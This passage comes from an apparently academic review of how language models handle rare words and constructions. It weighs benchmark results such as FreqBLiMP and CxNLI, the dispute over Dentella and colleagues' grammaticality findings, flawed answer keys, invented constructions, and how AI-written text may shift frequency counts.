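Guessing accounts for some of the difference. A model that guesses gets half of the FreqBLiMP pairs right but only a third of the CxNLI questions, so scores have less room to fall on FreqBLiMP. One way to allow for this is to divide each loss by the model's original advantage over guessing:

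- Gemma-4-31B on FreqBLiMP: (78.6 − 76.0) / (78.6 − 50) = 9 per cent
- o1-preview on CxNLI: (90 − 46) / (90 − 33) = 77 per cent

The difference is still large, so its main cause must be the content of the tests. FreqBLiMP averages over 67 contrasts, many of which are no harder with rare words. On the reflexive contrast, where the answer can depend on knowing that a bhikkhuni is a woman, the models lost 17.9 points on yes/no questions, or 44 per cent of their advantage over guessing.

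Every sentence in the second CxNLI set uses a form that also has a more familiar meaning, so a model can always err by choosing that meaning. A model that handles rare words in familiar patterns well could still misread these sentences, even though their words are familiar.

### Patterns and exceptions

Models usually handle the form of a rare feature better than its meaning. Algayres and colleagues found this for rare words, and the studies of *let alone* found it for constructions. Weissweiler and colleagues cite another example in their paper on rules and generalisation. In "so heavy that it fell", the weight causes the fall, but in "so happy that she won", the win causes the happiness. The models in that study failed to distinguish what follows from these two kinds of sentence.

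There are exceptions. Pythia-12B did equally well on the form and meaning of *let alone*, and models' scores drop a lot on passives with rare verbs, which are a test of form. When White and Arase grouped their contrasts by type and scored base models by sentence probability, the median change from common to very rare words was +0.4 points for word forms, −2.7 for sentence structure and −2.8 for meaning. With yes/no questions, the loss was larger for sentence structure (4.0 points) than for meaning (1.7). For rare words, whether the answer depends on knowledge of a particular word seems to matter more than whether the test concerns form or meaning.

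An average can hide large losses on particular features or tasks. The average loss on FreqBLiMP is small, but the losses on passives are about 15 points, and most of GPT-4o's loss on African American Vernacular English came from planning problems. The average also depends on the scoring method. When White and Arase placed each sentence after "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", the base models' average loss fell from 1.5 points to 0.8. A test that contains only difficult cases, like the second CxNLI set, keeps easy cases from masking large losses, but its score is a poor guide to how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

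When a sentence is hard to analyse, models tend to fall back on familiar associations. Madhusudan and colleagues describe a nested sentence in which a bicycle orbited something. Gemini instead paired the bicycle with "cycled around", and its written reasoning gave the more sensible meaning as the reason. But familiar associations can also mislead models on common items, as "sergeants have" did in FreqBLiMP.

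Written reasoning helped with nested sentences, olympiad puzzles and planning problems in African American Vernacular English, but it didn't seem to help with CxNLI. Weissweiler and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step prompting improved performance only on problems that require algorithmic reasoning. These results fit that finding, because nested sentences and puzzles can be solved with a step-by-step procedure, unlike the CxNLI questions. However, o1-preview was the only reasoning model tested on CxNLI, so the evidence from that benchmark is limited.

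### Competence, performance and the dispute over failures

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A reader who loses track of a nested sentence may know the grammar but have run out of working memory. Researchers disagree about whether a model's errors should be explained the same way.

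In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) argue that language models are insensitive to the meaning behind sentences. A later version of their paper lists ten unusual prompts, including "Fish fishermen catch eat worms", which is grammatical, and a question about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 each judged only one of the ten correctly. The researchers argue that people can work out such sentences on reflection, but that no comparable explanation is available for a model's systematic errors.

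Written reasoning weakens that argument because it gives a model something like time to reflect. In CenterBench, it greatly improved Claude's answers about deeply nested sentences.

The main experiment in the same paper used common words and constructions, so it is weak evidence about rarity. A typical item states that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Taken together, seven models did no better than chance, although GPT-4 scored 83 per cent. The 400 people who answered the same questions were mostly accurate. Dentella and colleagues conclude that current models do not understand language in the way people do.

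In December 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada published a study that asked models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct and found a bias towards answering yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that a model could have learned the grammar without learning what "grammatically correct" means. They made a minimal pair from each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two versions. The models gave the grammatical version the higher probability nearly every time, except with centre-embedding, where people had also scored only 47.1 per cent.

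The probabilities also correlated with human judgements. The more surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the less people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two versions of GPT-3. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact prompt people had seen, the bias towards answering yes disappeared in three of them. The two GPT-3 models were still close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

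Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this approach holds people and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models' scores came from comparing two. Leivada and colleagues also looked for a surprisal threshold to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the best one classified only about 60 per cent correctly.

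The point about standards is fair, since a model could rank the better of two sentences higher without identifying the other as wrong. The failure of a fixed cut-off is much weaker evidence, because length and rare words also raise surprisal, so any such cut-off would reject many good sentences.

Asking models about each sentence separately is closer to the human task, but *Explain-then-Process*, a 2025 study of grammatical judgements, reports that they typically begin by paraphrasing the sentence, which often obscures the feature they are supposed to judge. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, mainly agrees with Hu and colleagues and says that the original negative results "should be strongly qualified".

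In a reply to the comprehension experiment, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Participants scored 85.2 per cent if they could look back at the statement and 73.0 per cent if they could not. GPT-4 had scored 81 per cent on one-word answers, and the newer o1 scored 100 per cent.

The people who could look back at the text are the fairer comparison, because a model has access to the whole text while it answers, though Goldberg and colleagues consider reading without looking back more natural. GPT-4 did slightly worse than these people, and o1 did better. The original finding that people outperformed the models therefore partly holds for GPT-4, but not for o1.

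Some of the errors were also reasonable. Forty per cent of the questions concerned actions that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. If a model read that Mary kissed Alice and answered that Mary had been kissed, it was marked wrong, though many people would assume the same. Goldberg and colleagues found that people and the weakest models both made more errors on these questions.

In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that linguists designed traditional tests to study human competence, and that models, which learn language differently, have no competence in that sense. They compare models to aeroplanes, which fly without working like birds. In their view, a test can measure what a model does, but a good score doesn't show that the model has the knowledge a person would need to do the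 same.

This objection doesn't affect the basic question about robustness, whether accuracy falls on rare items, because that question is about performance. It does count against larger conclusions, such as Madhusudan and colleagues' claim to have found a basic limit on how models process structure. But *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise a competence because it differs from a human one. A model might handle nested sentences reliably but differently from a person. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the model's method, but consistent results across new words, depths and question types would be evidence that it has a reliable one.

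### Answer keys and rules that speakers do not follow

A test can also be wrong about the language. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that many tests assume strict rules, while people's use of language depends on context, frequency and similarity to familiar phrases. One earlier test assumed that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X. This holds for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob", but people would not infer from "Anne is more cheerful than careful" that careful is less cheerful than Anne.

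Goldberg and colleagues checked some of the labels by having people rate seven of the unusual sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). "More people have been to Russia than I have", which Dentella and colleagues label ungrammatical, averaged 4.85. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", which they label grammatical, averaged 1.44. Goldberg and colleagues report that the ratings contradict six of the seven labels, but one of those six averages 3.76, just below the midpoint of 4, so five is a safer count.

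Another label seems wrong even by the rules of grammar. Dentella and colleagues say that "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical and has the same structure as "Fish fishermen catch eat worms", but it is missing a verb. The full sentence would be "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", so the models that rejected the shorter version were probably right. Goldberg and colleagues' version, "Rats rats rat rat rats", has the right number of words.

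A model's answer can also depend on whose standard it is told to use. GPT-4o rated the sentence about rats 2 out of 7 when given the instructions for ordinary participants, and 7 when told to rate it as a professional linguist would. Neither rating alone would show whether the model can analyse the sentence.

These problems are less serious when people agree with the answer key, as most judges did for nearly all of the BLiMP pairs they saw. A model's errors on such pairs are hard to dismiss, whether or not people's knowledge takes the form of rules. The CxMP questions about "kicked at the ball" are weaker evidence because the judges agreed with the key much less often.

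How a model compares with people also depends on which people are tested. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) gives two difficulty scores for a 2018 olympiad puzzle in Gilbertese, a Pacific language, because one group of contestants scored 34 per cent and another scored 59 per cent. A model that scored 50 per cent would outperform only the first group.

### Constructions that do not exist

Models can also appear to recognise constructions that do not exist. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) gave GPT-4 six sentences with the same structure, such as six passives, plus a seventh as an example. They told GPT-4 that three of the six belonged to a type they had invented, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction", and asked it to pick them out. It almost always did so. By their measure, it grouped sentences consistently 90 to 95 per cent of the time, whatever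 the name or example.

Dunn and Eida conclude that this kind of test would confirm almost any false theory about a construction. However, the consistency score may be misleading. Each score comes from 100 prompts, and each prompt contains six sentences drawn at random from a set of 100. Six sentences make 15 pairs, so the prompts contain 1,500 pairs, while the full set makes 4,950 possible pairs. Most pairs that appeared would have appeared only once, so GPT-4 could not have grouped them inconsistently. Unless the measure excludes those pairs, random sorting would also score above 90 per cent.

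Dunn and Eida's second experiment used the internal representations of a Pythia model. A program split sentences of one type into two groups, and a classifier then learned to tell the groups apart. The classifier did this almost perfectly, and more accurately than it distinguished real constructions, even though Dunn and Eida found no grammatical difference between the groups. But the program had formed the groups from the same representations that the classifier used, so a high score was likely if the sentences varied strongly in any respect. The score therefore does not show that the model treated the groups as separate constructions.

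A task that tells a model there are three correct answers is a poor test of whether the model can tell if any exist. Tests of inference are less vulnerable to this problem because a model also has to draw the right conclusion from the construction. The comparison with *or* and the reversed sentences make the *let alone* test less vulnerable still.

### How results age

Test results can become outdated within a year or two. One cell in Dentella and colleagues' list of unusual prompts has no result because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3. Every model in the comparison table except Gemma 4 is at least a year old, so the performance gaps it shows are a poor guide to how often the best current models fail. The benchmark designs may still be useful for testing newer models.

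Models trained after a benchmark is published may learn its answers, so Goldberg and colleagues wrote new sentences for GPT-4o. White and Arase have released the program that generates FreqBLiMP, so other researchers can produce new pairs. Replacing the 99 questions in the second CxNLI set would take more work, because someone would have to find or write suitable sentences and check the answers again.

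The features may also become less rare as people and models publish more AI-written text. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. The nine models that were among the strongest available or close to it all used more rare word sequences than human writers did. They also more often gave lifeless subjects to verbs that usually describe people or animals, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail".

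Some of the difference may come from the choice of human text, since Clark and colleagues compared the models' conversations with film and television subtitles. They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves meaning but tends to replace unusual wording. Rare word sequences became less frequent after translation, which suggests that the models had used unusual wording where more ordinary wording was available. The effect was smaller in essays than in conversations and coding.

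Clark and colleagues suspect that rewarding short, correct answers in training encourages dense language. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out optional words such as *that*, including in constructions this training did not cover. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that it caused the larger models' habits. Those habits can also change quickly, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

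*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that the construction "X rather than Y" has already become far more frequent in papers on language technology, especially in those written by models. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that five models used a "not X but Y" construction in Mandarin 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did.

If enough AI-written text enters pretraining corpora, older frequency counts will become less accurate. Speer's word list stops at about 2021, so it could classify a word as rare even though the word is common in the AI-written text used to train a newer model. None of these three studies measured how much AI-written text current pretraining corpora contain, so the size of the problem is unknown. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting features in the pretraining corpus of the model they are testing, or at least in text from the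 same period.
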